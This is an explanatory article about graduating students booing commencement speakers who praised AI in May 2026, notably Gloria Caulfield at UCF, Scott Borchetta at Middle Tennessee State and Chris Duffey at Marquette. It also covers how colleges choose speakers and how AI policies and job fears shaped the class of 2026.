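# The booing of commencement speakers who praised AI in May 2026

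## How AI came up at the 2026 graduation ceremonies

In May 2026, graduating students at several American universities booed commencement speakers who praised artificial intelligence (AI). In the two best-known cases, the property executive Gloria Caulfield called AI the next industrial revolution at the University of Central Florida on May 8, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told University of Arizona graduates on May 15 that AI would touch every profession. Students also booed a record executive at Middle Tennessee State University and an "AI evangelist" from the software company Adobe at Marquette University in Milwaukee. At Glendale Community College, outside Phoenix, the president drew boos when explaining that a new AI system was reading out the names. NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) covered four of these incidents on May 20. The same day,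 Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, reported for the Associated Press on "stadium-wide boos" at several campuses. By then videos of the jeering had gone viral, according to *In desperate times, graduates find hope in humiliating tech CEOs* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, pointed out for Fortune magazine that the same students used AI heavily, sometimes to cheat.

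The AI discussed on stage was mostly generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. The most familiar example is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as building and testing a small program, with little supervision. News reports often described the graduates as members of Gen Z, the generation born from about 1997 to 2012, though pollsters' age limits vary slightly.

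Several speeches also relied on the claim that AI will spread through work and life whatever anyone decides, so people can only adapt to it or help shape it. Schmidt put this most briefly in Arizona: "The question is not whether AI will shape the world. It will." A graduate could accept that forecast and still reject the conclusion about what people can do. Maggie Simmons, a University of Denver student who told NPR that she would have booed too, expected AI to take jobs. She complained that this would happen "especially without regulation", which implies that a government could still change the outcome.

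### Who speaks at a commencement, and who chooses

A commencement is the ceremony where an American college or university awards its degrees, usually with an invited speaker. Large universities often hold separate ceremonies for different subjects. The University of Central Florida (UCF) planned six ceremonies over two days in May 2026, with six speakers and nearly 10,000 degrees to award, according to UCF (2026). A speaker there might address business students, or artists and journalists.

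Colleges choose their speakers in different ways. Walter Kimbrough, who led colleges for nearly two decades, said in an interview that some campuses have a committee, some survey their students, and on many the president decides with a few advisers (Kimbrough, 2024). The president nearly always has the final say, and has to answer for the choice if it goes badly. Syracuse University (2018) gave students an unusually large role. An all-student committee reviewed the public nominations and proposed a list, and the chancellor chose from it, considering relevance, availability and cost. Northern Michigan University's *Guideline* reserves final approval for the trustees. Idaho State University's *Call for Honorary Degree and Commencement Speaker Nominations* (2025) opened nominations to faculty, staff, alumni and friends of the university, but ruled out anyone with a "controversial or polarizing"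 history.

Many speakers also receive an honorary degree, which a university gives for notable achievement without requiring any classes. Oxford awarded the first in the late 1470s, according to *Controversies Swirl Around Honorary Degrees* (Drozdowski, 2022). A few universities, including Cornell, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, do not award them.

Faculty and administrators at Arizona were already arguing over who should approve honorary degrees before Schmidt arrived. The Faculty Senate, which represents the professors, used to vote on each nominee. Under the University of Arizona's *Honorary Degrees Procedure* (2025), a nine-member committee now advises the president, who appoints the committee and makes the decision. One seat belongs to the head of the University of Arizona Foundation, the university's fundraising arm, which may also nominate people. Arizona Luminaria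 (2026) reported that the senate voted 42 to 4 in February 2026 to ask for the old procedure back, and that the senate's chair refused to lead the faculty procession at commencement. The university replied that the new process matched those of its peers and still included faculty. The dispute did not concern AI, but it does mean that some of Arizona's professors already thought the president had too much freedom in deciding whom to honor.

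Money is one reason colleges so often invite executives and donors to speak at commencement. Kimbrough said that colleges invite successful alumni "generally with the hopes of that alumnus becoming a major donor", and politicians in the hope of public funds. Celebrities bring publicity, and he called commencement the largest branding event of a college's year. Drozdowski cites a study of the University of Vermont in which 35 of the 60 people who received honorary degrees between 2002 and 2012 had also donated, giving a total of $13.6 million. That overlap does not prove that anyone bought a degree, since universities seek out the same prominent people for honors and donations. One of UCF's six speakers in May 2026, the investment manager Barry Miller, had given the university $50 million that spring to establish a business college in his name, the largest gift in its history. The other five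 were a hospital executive, Caulfield, the president of an accrediting body, a Space Force general and the head of Microsoft's science division.

The preference is old. *New American Idols?*, a study of 2,315 speakers at 52 institutions between 1955 and 2003, found that choices shifted over the period toward groups economically useful to the university. Keith Whittington collected the names of announced speakers at nearly 500 colleges for spring 2017. He reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Skewed Line-Up of Commencement Speakers* that explicitly political figures made up only a fifth of them, and that celebrities, business leaders and people with inspiring life stories were far more common. Prominent universities could get Mark Zuckerberg or Tim Cook, while state and regional ones turned to their own wealthy alumni, donors and local business owners.

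Colleges also had reason to choose speakers from outside politics, because the protests their presidents had learned to fear were political. In 2017 an audience at Bethune-Cookman University in Florida booed Betsy DeVos, then the education secretary, throughout her speech, and in 2024 protests over the war in Gaza disrupted ceremonies across the country. Whittington observed that inviting an astronaut or the president of a coffee company made a protest less likely, though it could not rule one out. A vice president of a property developer and the head of a record label were similar choices. In 2026 such speakers were booed over AI, which many of them probably regarded as ordinary business news.

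### Four years of college with AI

Most of the class of 2026 started college in the fall of 2022, after the pandemic had interrupted their high school years. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, near the end of their first semester. OpenAI (2026) calls them "the first generation to start and finish college with ChatGPT", which is slightly inaccurate because they enrolled before its release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called them the last class to start college before ChatGPT. Both descriptions fit for practical purposes, since these students chose a college, and often a major, before ChatGPT was released, but did nearly all of their coursework when it was available.

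Their teachers' first response was largely restrictive. Igor Chirikov, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used a language model to analyze 31,692 syllabi from a large public university in Texas, dated 2021 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) reports that between spring 2023 and fall 2025, the share of course materials dealing with AI that had cheating and academic integrity as their main theme fell from 63 percent to 49 percent. Over the same period, requests that students credit their use of AI rose from 1 percent to 29 percent. The strict early rules eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities.

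By the end, whether students could use AI depended largely on the task. Among the Texas policies that mentioned drafting or revising, 79 percent prohibited AI for those tasks, compared with 20 percent of those that mentioned coding or technical work. These figures come from one university, and others may differ, but they suggest that arts graduates at a ceremony had faced far more prohibitions than graduates who mostly wrote programs.

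*From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) tracks AI rules by semester in a second set of syllabi, more than 3,300 from St. John Fisher University, a small private institution in Rochester, New York. The share banning generative AI outright fell from 57 percent in fall 2023 to 23 percent in fall 2025. Some of that drop came from a change in the form. Instructors at first had to choose one label for the whole course (prohibited, permitted or required), but from fall 2024 they could set a rule for each assignment, so a teacher who objected to AI only in essays no longer had to forbid it everywhere. Complete bans fell from 52 percent to 32 percent of syllabi when the form changed. The later drop, from 34 percent in spring 2025 to 23 percent in fall 2025, happened under the same form and looks more like a real change in instructors' views. Still, 59 percent of fall 2025 syllabi prohibited AI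 for at least some work. The number of courses requiring students to use AI had grown from 14 to 79, out of several hundred.

Restrictions on AI loosened late and unevenly for the class of 2026, with much of the change coming in their senior year. Instructors often had no policy from above to follow. In *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), one instructor described "lots of confusion" among students who had to keep track of a different rule for every course. Written policies did not necessarily help. *Wording Matters* (2026), which examined the policies of 101 American universities and interviewed 20 instructors and 20 students, found that instructors in the same discipline interpreted the same wording in incompatible ways. The policies were also clearer about what they forbade than about how students could show they had complied.

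Bans on AI were also not always enforced. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study at a liberal arts college, quotes a student who wanted bans enforced and said that "right now it absolutely is not" happening. Honest students had reason to resent this. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies Gen Z's attitudes to AI, told Rogelberg that students feared AI would weaken their critical thinking but kept using it because not using it seemed worse. Many hid their use. Universities also sent mixed signals. Arizona State had been working with OpenAI on tools for higher education since about 2024, while Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to proctor all in-person exams, largely because of AI cheating.

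By May 2026, AI systems could do a good share of the work these graduates had trained for. They had advanced furthest in coding, where people with little training could "vibe code" by describing a program in plain language and having the AI write it. *The Class of 2026 is cooked* (Jones, 2026) describes a business analytics student who used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rewrite her resume for each job and to build projects to show recruiters, including one that predicted whether an online shopper would buy. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had cut staff after concluding that AI agents could do their work. AI could also do office work, and Chirikov used a language model to label syllabi that would have taken people about 3,000 hours to label by hand. Generative tools could turn written descriptions into illustrations, page designs and short videos, and could produce whole songs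 with vocals. "AI is rewriting production as we sit here," the record executive Scott Borchetta told the graduates in Tennessee. Employers were not necessarily using AI for all of this. Rogelberg notes a March 2026 Anthropic report that found AI could take over most tasks in fields such as law, management and computer science, but only in theory.

Employers had begun to ask for AI skills. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), which represents campus career offices and recruiters, surveyed employers in February and March 2026. Its report, *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026), found that they attached AI requirements to far more entry-level jobs than they had six months earlier. The chief executive of Newell Brands, a consumer products company, told a Semafor conference that the company had stopped hiring people who were not "AI-proficient or AI-fluent". Such phrases don't make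 clear what a new graduate needs to be able to do. *AI Skills for College Graduates*, from the higher education research organization Ithaka S+R, points out that these skills are as new to employers as they are to students. Sami Wargo, who had just graduated from Marquette in digital media, kept finding job descriptions that told applicants to "collaborate with AI". "I don't know what that means," she told Hollingsworth and Gecker. Most of her classes had banned her from using AI.

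## University of Central Florida: Gloria Caulfield, May 8

Gloria Caulfield spoke at 7 p.m. on Friday, May 8, at the third of UCF's six ceremonies. She is vice president of strategic alliances at the Tavistock Development Company, the developer of Orlando's Lake Nona community, and president of the Lake Nona Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies for building "healthy, sustainable, and inspired communities" (quoted in Kotaku, 2026). UCF introduced her mainly for her work in health care. She had created the Lake Nona Impact Forum, a summit on health innovation, and used to work for AdventHealth, the hospital company whose regional chief executive addressed UCF's nursing and medical graduates that afternoon. Caulfield did not study at UCF, but the university's medical school is in Lake Nona, which may have led to the invitation.

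Caulfield spoke to graduates of the Nicholson School of Communication and Media and the College of Arts and Humanities. Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her for Saying AI* lists journalism, advertising, digital media, and film and television production among their majors, and adds that these fields often come up in discussions of AI's harms. UCF assigned an AI specialist, Peter Lee, who runs Microsoft's work on using AI in science, to speak to the engineering and computer science graduates the following evening.

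### The speech

Caulfield spoke for about 11 minutes, roughly three of them on AI, according to Chloe Greenberg of Orlando Weekly. UCF streamed the ceremony on YouTube, and the speech begins about an hour and a quarter into the video. The printed program, UCF's *Spring Commencement* (2026), lists the address before the conferral of degrees, so the graduates had not yet crossed the stage when she spoke.

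Caulfield began by thanking the university's staff and telling the graduates to "soak in this experience", according to the student news site Knight News. Then she talked about famous leaders who had once been dreamers like them, including Bill Clinton, the skier Lindsey Vonn, the basketball player Magic Johnson and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whose career she described at length. According to The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report, she lost part of the crowd by praising wealthy executives. Nobody had booed yet. She went on to praise theater, music and art as medicine, citing research on their importance to human health. This passage was probably the best suited to these graduates, but most later coverage left it out.

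AI came up about six minutes into Caulfield's speech, according to Moneywise's *Florida graduation speaker booed for calling AI 'the next industrial revolution'*. She had been talking about change, calling it exciting and then daunting. "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution," she said. 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’* describes murmurs, a pause, and then loud boos. Caulfield laughed, stepped back from the lectern and turned to the people behind her, who included UCF's president, its provost and the deans of both colleges, according to the program. "What happened?" she asked. Someone in the crowd yelled "AI sucks!" Caulfield said she had struck a chord and asked whether she could finish.

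404 Media reported that thousands booed, which is probably an overestimate. The university awarded an average of about 1,650 degrees per ceremony that weekend, and some of those present did not boo.

Caulfield then said that AI had not been "a factor in our lives" until a few years earlier. The graduates cheered before she could finish the contrast she was making. Moneywise judged the applause to be as loud as the first boos. "We've got a bipolar topic here, I see," she said, and went on to say that AI capabilities were now "in the palm of our hands". The graduates booed again. "Oh, I love it," she said. "Passion, let's go."

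By "bipolar" she seems to have meant that the room was split. Two local television stations also reported a change of mood. News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* refers to a "divided reaction", and FOX 35's *UCF graduates boo commencement speaker over AI remarks* reported that the cheer softened the mood. Kotaku and Dupré (2026), in *Graduation Speaker Shocked When She’s Loudly Booed by Students for Saying AI*, instead saw a single consistent opinion, with the graduates booing AI and cheering the memory of life without it. That reading fits the words better, since a graduate who liked AI had little reason to cheer that sentence.

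Accounts of the remaining minutes differ. Moneywise reports that Caulfield had to pause for boos a few more times, while The Blaze's *Commencement speaker praises AI and globalism* (2026), from a conservative outlet that disliked her message, describes a subdued crowd. She compared AI's arrival to that of the internet, email, cell phones and text messages, and asked the audience not to giggle. She said people had felt the same "trepidations and concerns" then, but the result was "a game-changer for global economic development" and the rise of companies like Apple, Google and Meta. *She Praised AI in Her Graduation Speech* (Shibu, 2026) summarizes her argument as being that AI would also eventually create new opportunities and industries.

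Caulfield was more conciliatory near the end of her speech. She said AI, "alongside human intelligence", could help solve "some of humanity's greatest problems". She ended by stressing the importance of communication and calling AI an industrial revolution for the third time. Her closing gave people a role in what AI might achieve but did not address whether the graduates would find paid work.

### Why the graduates objected

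None of the ten UCF graduates named in news stories defended the speech, although one had not booed and another was optimistic about finding work. Reporters tend to quote people with strong feelings, so these interviews cannot show how many graduates in the arena shared their views. They are more useful for learning why people booed.

Jobs came up most often. Ethan Lubin, 22, who booed, had a degree in media production and management and was looking for work as a video editor. He told the Times that companies had been using AI to "replace artists rather than work alongside them". Madison Fuentes, who had studied creative writing, told News 6 that AI was "taking away job opportunities from us". Don Strouble, who was going into journalism, thought that career was compromised too, and Jason Gansham told Knight News that graduates were applying for the entry-level positions that AI seemed most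 likely to eliminate. Some students told FOX 35 that AI could also lower wages in creative fields. None of the ten described losing a particular job to AI. They were worried about a job market that most of them were just entering. News 6 also cited a survey by the education company Cengage in which few recent graduates had found full-time work.

Max Pascual, 23, who received a fine arts degree that day, raised a different objection. Pascual wrote to the Times that people who promote generative AI do not understand that artists find the labor itself fulfilling. Making something involves "so many intricate and deliberate decisions", Pascual wrote, many of them drawn from the artist's own life, and "an AI model has not lived or experienced anything." Because this objection concerns the value of doing the work, it would apply even if every artist in the arena had a job waiting.

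Modar Kajo, a 30-year-old film graduate, started from a similar idea but was more hopeful. Kajo called AI an extraordinary tool that would transform the world, but one "by definition unable to create a real-life story that hasn't been told". Kajo admitted that some people would think it naive to call any job AI-proof, but was "still quite happy about my chances for the foreseeable future". That optimism also depends on studios and audiences caring enough about the difference between human and AI stories to pay for it, and Lubin complained that companies were already choosing not to.

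Several graduates thought that Caulfield had misjudged her audience. "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" Fuentes asked. Lubin said that praising AI at a college of arts and humanities "kind of goes against the humanities part". Pascual would have preferred Walt Disney to Bezos as an example, a generic choice but one that would have shown that Caulfield knew she was speaking to artists. Dillon Delaney, the graduate who did not boo, had majored in digital media with a minor in computer science. He still called the speech "tone deaf" in an interview for the Miami Herald's *UCF graduates boo 'tone deaf' speaker who praised AI*, partly because he felt a property executive had little in common with the graduates or their plans.

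For some of them, AI was part of a wider resentment of business leaders. Houda Eletr, a Nicholson School graduate who also writes for Orlando Weekly, told the paper that Caulfield was a "corporate mouthpiece" and objected to hearing artists lectured about Bezos and Howard Schultz, the former head of Starbucks. Strouble accused businesspeople of trying to "force a state of acceptance" of something hostile to graduates' livelihoods, the environment and people living near data centers.

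This makes it hard to say how much of the anger was about AI alone, but the timing offers some evidence. Caulfield talked about Bezos for some time without being booed, and the boos came within seconds of her mentioning AI. Alexander Rose Tyson, 22, a graduate in animation and visualization, told the Times that the crowd had not booed "from the start" and that the change came with the "glazing", or excessive praise, of AI. Tyson said nobody in particular started it, and "It was just sort of like a collective, 'This sucks.'" The Bezos passage may have made the audience less patient, but the praise of AI set off the booing.

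### The "Art of AI" course

Arts students at UCF were already arguing about AI that spring. In April a student newspaper, The Charge, covered a dispute over "The Art of AI", a new course in the School of Visual Arts and Design. The UCF College of Arts and Humanities publicized the article in a notice saying that animation and visualization students were concerned about how the course could affect the role of AI in their studies. According to The Star, students feared learning to use the technology at the expense of their technical and artistic skills. That fear is separate from the fear of losing jobs. A degree has room for only so many courses, and a student who came to learn animation might resent taking one on AI even in a strong job market. Tyson had just graduated from the same program.

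Emkay Manfull, an 18-year-old freshman in graphic design, had given up AI for ethical and environmental reasons. She told the Times that she had heard all year from teachers, classes and visiting speakers that "everybody has to start using AI or else you're going to fall behind". Manfull was not graduating, so her account is evidence of pressure on campus to use AI, but not of why anyone booed.

UCF was promoting AI to students in every subject. In spring 2026 it introduced a course called "Artificial Intelligence for All", which was open to all majors, required no programming experience, and taught students to use AI tools and understand how they work. The university described the course as a foundation for a wider initiative to give students "vital AI fluency skills for the marketplace". Its description did not make it compulsory. Manfull complained of hearing the same warning over and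 over. Graduates who had also heard it all year then heard a version of it from Caulfield, at a ceremony meant to celebrate what they had already learned.

### The case for Caulfield

Some people online defended Caulfield, arguing that AI was here to stay and that the graduates were punishing her for telling the truth. Fox News also wrote that "she's not wrong", but questioned her choice of audience. The public relations executive Ronn Torossian was much harsher on the students in *University of Central Florida Has Many Unemployable Graduates*. He praised Caulfield, who kept her temper and finished her speech, for handling the boos "with grace".

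There is also a case for Caulfield's choice of subject. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee argued in The Royal Gazette's *AI the unwanted guest at graduation ceremonies* (2026) that no speaker in 2026 could talk credibly about the future without mentioning AI. A speech that avoided it might have seemed evasive to these graduates. Lee interviewed Jeff Shesol, a former speechwriter for President Clinton, who advised speakers not to patronize graduates and to acknowledge the difficulties ahead. Caulfield did say that change could be daunting, but she spent far longer on why it would turn out well.

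Fuentes answered the charge that students could not face reality by saying that young people were not struggling to accept AI, "because we know that AI exists", but found it hard to see AI take work away from them. Kajo also expected AI to transform the world. Of the ten, only Eletr rejected Caulfield's forecast outright, predicting that the next industrial revolution would come from the people who booed and would be "humans for humans".

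The defense therefore doesn't address most of the graduates' complaint. Caulfield claimed that AI would change the economy enormously and that the change would be good for people like her audience. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Her evidence for the second was the internet, which did create large companies and new kinds of work. But a new industry can add jobs without hiring the people whose jobs it removed, so the success of Google is little comfort to a video editor. Moneywise, which was fairly sympathetic to her, noted that the job market had come through frightening periods before, but that this does not make the next few years less worrying for someone about to start student loan payments.

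Her comparison with the Industrial Revolution has the same weakness. Dupré wondered whether Caulfield knew the word "Dickensian", which describes the poverty and brutal working conditions of nineteenth-century England. Caulfield was presumably thinking of the eventual prosperity, but the graduates had more reason to think about the people who lived through the transition.

### Responses from Caulfield, Tavistock and UCF

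Caulfield's only known public comment is an Instagram post that Kotaku quoted. She called the ceremony "an extraordinary evening" and wrote that she was "humbled" to have spent it "igniting optimism and potential in our future leaders". She did not mention the boos in the quoted part of the post. She did not return a voicemail from News 6. Tavistock did not respond to the Times or to an email asking for her comments for the Miami Herald story.

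A UCF spokesperson declined to comment to FOX 35, and the university's media office did not answer the Miami Herald's request. News 6 asked whether UCF reviews commencement speeches in advance, but its report contains no reply. It is therefore unclear whether anyone at the university read the line about the industrial revolution beforehand and thought it suitable for arts graduates. No later explanation from Caulfield, Tavistock or UCF has been found.

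### How the clip spread

Most people saw the speech as a two-minute clip. The Nerd Stash (2026) traced it to the TikTok user Kennethudut and reproduced a copy posted on X on May 10. Late that evening, Florida time, the software engineer Cabel Sasser commented on Caulfield's evident surprise: "when you're inside the bubble, you think everybody else is."

The most widely seen post came on May 11 from June Sternbach, who works for the satirical newspaper The Onion. "The tech world has genuinely not grappled with how many people despise them," Sternbach wrote above the clip. By the evening of May 13, the post had more than 6 million views and 63,000 likes, according to the Miami Herald. ABC News' *UCF graduation speaker met with boos amid remarks on AI* (2026) carried the clip on May 12. Friends in Alabama texted Delaney that they had seen it on CNN.

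The clip left out most of the speech, including the Bezos story and the praise of the arts. Viewers saw an executive praise AI, get booed, and look baffled. This may be why people online mostly argued about whether she was right about AI, while graduates who heard all 11 minutes also complained about the billionaires and the platitudes.

When Eric Schmidt spoke in Arizona on May 15, students there could have got the idea of booing from the UCF clip, which had been national news for several days. That is much less likely at Middle Tennessee State and Marquette, because both held their ceremonies on May 9, the day after Caulfield spoke and a day before the earliest dated copy of the clip.

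## Middle Tennessee State and Marquette: Scott Borchetta and Chris Duffey

Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU), in Murfreesboro, held the last of its three spring ceremonies at 2 p.m. on Saturday, May 9, the day after Caulfield's speech in Florida. The speaker, Scott Borchetta, founded the record label Big Machine in 2005 and became known for signing a teenage Taylor Swift. His audience was more mixed than Caulfield's, since the ceremony was for graduates in education, business, and media and entertainment (MTSU, 2026).

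MTSU renamed the media graduates' college after Borchetta in August 2025 to honor his $15 million donation, $10 million of which it had already received, according to *MTSU College of Media and Entertainment named for Scott Borchetta* (2025) in the student newspaper, MTSU Sidelines. The chairman of the trustees called the donation the largest unsolicited investment in the university's history. Country Aircheck's *MTSU Re-names College For Scott Borchetta* reported that Borchetta and his wife, Sandi, intended the money for new technology and hands-on learning.

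MTSU might well have invited Borchetta without the gift. *Agent of Next* (2026), the university's profile of him, describes the college as home to one of the country's top music business schools, and the head of a successful label is an obvious choice to address its graduates. He had also recorded songs in an MTSU studio as a young man. But the gift affected how people judged the speech. A Nashville Scene columnist asked whether rich people were now paying universities for the pleasure of "utterly demoralizing their students".

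### Borchetta's exchange with the crowd

Borchetta had been talking about AI for some time before the boos began. Early in the speech he called it the biggest challenge facing the media business, and the crowd was still receptive, according to Gizmodo's *The Booing Will Continue Until Commencement Speeches Improve* (2026). He then described how he had warned the record industry about streaming and learned to profit from it. He called AI "a much bigger genie, and it ain't getting back in the bottle," in remarks quoted by MTSU (2026). He said most of his artists over 30 were "deathly afraid" of it, and that he had told them, as he now told the graduates, that an unused tool is like a fine instrument left in its case.

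The country music site Whiskey Riff's *Big Machine Records CEO, Scott Borchetta, Booed At Commencement Ceremony* (2026) instead reports murmurs and boos at every mention of AI. Gizmodo's version is probably more accurate. Whiskey Riff also says Borchetta called AI a "delivery tool" that everyone must embrace, but MTSU's longer quotation shows he was talking about streaming.

Borchetta was booed while listing the changes he had seen in the music business. He said streaming had rewritten its economics and social media had rewritten how people discover music, then added, "AI is rewriting production as we sit here." Stereogum, a music site whose writer loathed the speech but described the video closely, reported "scattered boos" after that line. Borchetta raised his eyebrows. "I know it. Deal with it," he said. "Like I said, it's a tool." The boos got louder. He told the graduates they could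 "hear me now, or you can pay me later", and a few people laughed. As the jeering went on, he told them to "do something about it". He called AI a tool once more and told them to make it work for them.

Whiskey Riff also quotes him as saying that what the graduates had learned in their first year "may already be obsolete". The site was especially scornful of this remark because the audience had just paid for that education. But in its quotation the line comes after "Make it work for you", with a gap between them, so it cannot have caused the earlier boos.

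Borchetta's reply probably made the booing worse. Stereogum and Gizmodo both describe a stronger reaction after "Deal with it", and telling people to deal with something they fear is likely to annoy them. Booing can also grow on its own, as people who had hesitated hear others start. The size of the first reaction is less certain. FOX 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech* (2026) reported that "many graduates" booed the line about production, and the student reporter for MTSU Sidelines also wrote that many people booed, including some who were not graduating. Gizmodo found the boos barely audible in the video, so the recording is a poor guide to how many people joined in.

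The reply also repeated the claim that had offended people. Because Borchetta scolded the graduates and praised AI at the same time, it is hard to tell which they were booing. Graduates booed Caulfield's next favorable remark about AI even after she asked politely whether she could finish, so politeness might not have prevented the boos for Borchetta either, though it might have kept him out of the news. When video of his speech spread around May 19, ten days after he gave it, most outlets quoted the line "Deal with it."

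Borchetta mentioned AI again after the crowd quieted. He advised the graduates to focus on the craft of making things rather than on any one platform, because platforms come and go while good storytelling keeps its value. "AI is not going to change that," he said. None of the accounts reports boos at this point, which suggests the graduates could tolerate the subject when a speaker put limits on what AI would replace.

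### AI in music production

Borchetta's claim about production was broadly right. Song generators such as Suno turn a written description into a complete recording in one step, doing work otherwise shared by songwriters, singers, session musicians and engineers. At a Wharton business school graduation that spring, Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon played a house track he had made with Suno and said it had taken ten seconds, according to Stereogum. Stereogum's writer hated the song, but some buyers, such as a business that needs background music, may care less about quality than about getting a song immediately for almost nothing.

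Solomon's track shows how cheap it had become to produce a song, but not how many people had lost work as a result, which depends partly on who uses the tools. A songwriter might make demos with AI instead of hiring a band and so finish more songs, while the session players lose a day's pay. Borchetta's advice suits the songwriter much better than the players, and some of the graduates presumably hoped to earn a living from work like theirs.

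The best argument for Borchetta's advice is that he had already seen the industry resist a technology and lose. CD sales collapsed whether or not record labels approved of streaming, and the labels that learned how it worked were better placed to negotiate. He also told the graduates that their judgment "cannot be disrupted" and their taste "cannot be automated", and his warning against investing in platforms applies to AI products too. Even his remark about obsolete lessons is reasonable in this context, since the software a student learns in the first year of a media degree may well be out of date by the fourth, though an ear for a good song will still be useful.

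Streaming benefited labels much more than musicians. Gizmodo cites a 2021 New York Times report that about 13,000 of the seven million artists on Spotify, or roughly one in 500, were receiving $50,000 or more in royalties. Borchetta adapted as a label owner who had a catalog of recordings to bargain with. A new graduate could follow his example and still end up like the musicians who earned less. Comparing AI to streaming also understates what is new about AI. Streaming changed how listeners got a recording, but someone still had to make it. Even if taste can't be automated, a company using AI may need fewer people who have it.

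MTSU defended the speech in a statement to the video agency Storyful, quoted by FOX 10 Phoenix. The university said it remained "compassionate about our students' concerns and questions about AI affecting their careers". It said Borchetta had encouraged students to explore AI as a tool and reminded them that human creativity would always matter most. The statement fairly summarizes his prepared remarks but omits his answer to the students who objected. The university's report on the ceremony quotes him at length about the genie and the fine instrument but doesn't mention the boos.

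### Objections to Duffey at Marquette

On the same Saturday, Marquette University, a Jesuit university in Milwaukee, held its undergraduate ceremony with Chris Duffey as speaker. Marquette had originally left the date open between May 9 and May 10 because it had booked the Milwaukee Bucks' arena and had to wait for the basketball team's playoff schedule. Marquette University's *Highlights from Marquette’s 2026 Commencement ceremonies* (2026) confirms the May 9 date and lists 1,842 undergraduates in the class.

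Marquette announced Duffey as its speaker on February 23, so its students, unlike the graduates in Florida and Tennessee, had almost eleven weeks to object to their speaker's connection with AI. Duffey, a Marquette alumnus, runs AI and agentic systems at Adobe. *Marquette alumnus, AI leader Chris Duffey to serve as 2026 Commencement speaker* (Marquette University, 2026) credits his leadership for the growth of Firefly, Adobe's family of generative AI models. He had also written a business book, *Superhuman Innovation*, with an AI as co-author. Marquette would give him an honorary doctorate, and its president, Kimo Ah Yun, said that Duffey's commitment to ethical uses of AI reflected Jesuit values.

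Marquette Wire's *A ‘slap in the face’* (2026) reported that more than 200 accounts expressed disapproval under the Instagram announcement, which came with an AI-adapted photo of Duffey. Elena Metinidis, who wrote the story for the student newspaper, later told WUWM, the local public radio station, that she had interviewed eight students and that four had separately used the phrase in her headline. In the interview, *Marquette students are criticizing its choice for a graduation speaker* (2026), she said that students had not known who Duffey was before the announcement. They were angry with Marquette for giving AI a platform.

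Hollingsworth and Gecker reported that a student petition demanded a different speaker, but they did not quote it or say how many people signed. Students gave Metinidis several reasons for opposing Duffey. Amy Henry, a senior in communication, found it "appalling" to have a speaker with a career in AI when AI was putting so many students' careers at risk. Gigi Martin, a graduating computer science student, called the choice tone-deaf. Kian Howe thought AI was "a wonderful tool that's going to help the world" but had no place in higher education because it diminished the value of a degree.

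In *We want a commencement speech, not a Silicon Valley lecture* (2026), the Marquette Wire's editorial board added an environmental objection. Marquette had set up a sustainability task force in response to Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment, and the editors thought that honoring someone from an industry that uses so much energy and water contradicted that commitment. They also compared Duffey with earlier speakers, including the basketball player Dwyane Wade and the actress Marlee Matlin, and complained that students were tired of hearing about AI.

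Marquette kept Duffey as its speaker. Kevin Conway, a university spokesman, told the Marquette Wire that Duffey's leadership in AI fit the university's Catholic, Jesuit mission. He said a committee that includes two members of the student government reviews nominations for honorary degrees and advises the provost and president, and the trustees make the final decision. Students therefore had some formal part in the process, though Marquette would not have learned much about the mood of the senior class from two committee members. Kiley Brockway, a senior, took her objections directly to the acting provost. She thought the administration should hold an open dialogue about how students wanted to be represented. The editorial board complained that the university had shown "little to no response".

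### Duffey's speech and Sami Wargo's complaint

The booing at Marquette was much milder than at UCF. Sami Wargo, a 21-year-old graduate in digital media, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that she and students around her had booed Duffey's message. Dave Lee's column in The Royal Gazette describes "some mild booing" on the livestream as Duffey began to speak, and one student giving him two prominent thumbs down. If the boos started that early, before he had said much, they were directed at his job and at Marquette's decision to invite him.

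He went on gently, telling the graduates that the Jesuits had also emerged in a time of upheaval, shaped by the printing press and scientific discovery, and had built an education meant to form people with judgment and integrity. He said change that used to take generations could now happen in the time it takes to refresh a social media feed, and asked how anyone could prepare for a future like that. "You already have," he said. "You went to Marquette." He asked for leaders who were ethical, principled and human, and told the graduates, "Innovation will reveal what can be done, but only you can decide what should ..."

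Conway told Lee that the speech was about the broader application of intelligence and insight, not AI. The excerpts Marquette published support him, since none contains the term "AI". But the university later posted an excerpt on its AI website under the title *Ignatian Discernment in the Age of AI*. Ignatian discernment is the careful, prayerful way of making decisions taught by the Jesuits' founder, Ignatius of Loyola. Marquette had presented Duffey as an AI leader from the start, so graduates had good reason to hear a speech about "innovation" as a speech about AI.

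Duffey's message is easier to defend than Caulfield's or Borchetta's. He argued that technology leaves moral questions open and that people with a broad education should help answer them. He did not promise that AI would create jobs or tell anyone to get used to it. Many of his critics at Marquette believed something similar, which is partly why they found his selection galling. There was also a reasonable case for hearing this message from him, because someone responsible for how AI behaves in widely used software has to deal with those questions at work.

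The weak point is the word "you", because a graduate looking for a first job does not decide whether an employer should use AI. Wargo had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one, and was still puzzling over what employers meant when they advertised for someone to "collaborate with AI". Employers had decided what they wanted from her, and most of her professors had limited what she could practice by banning AI. People like Duffey had far more say than she did over AI and the work it was changing.

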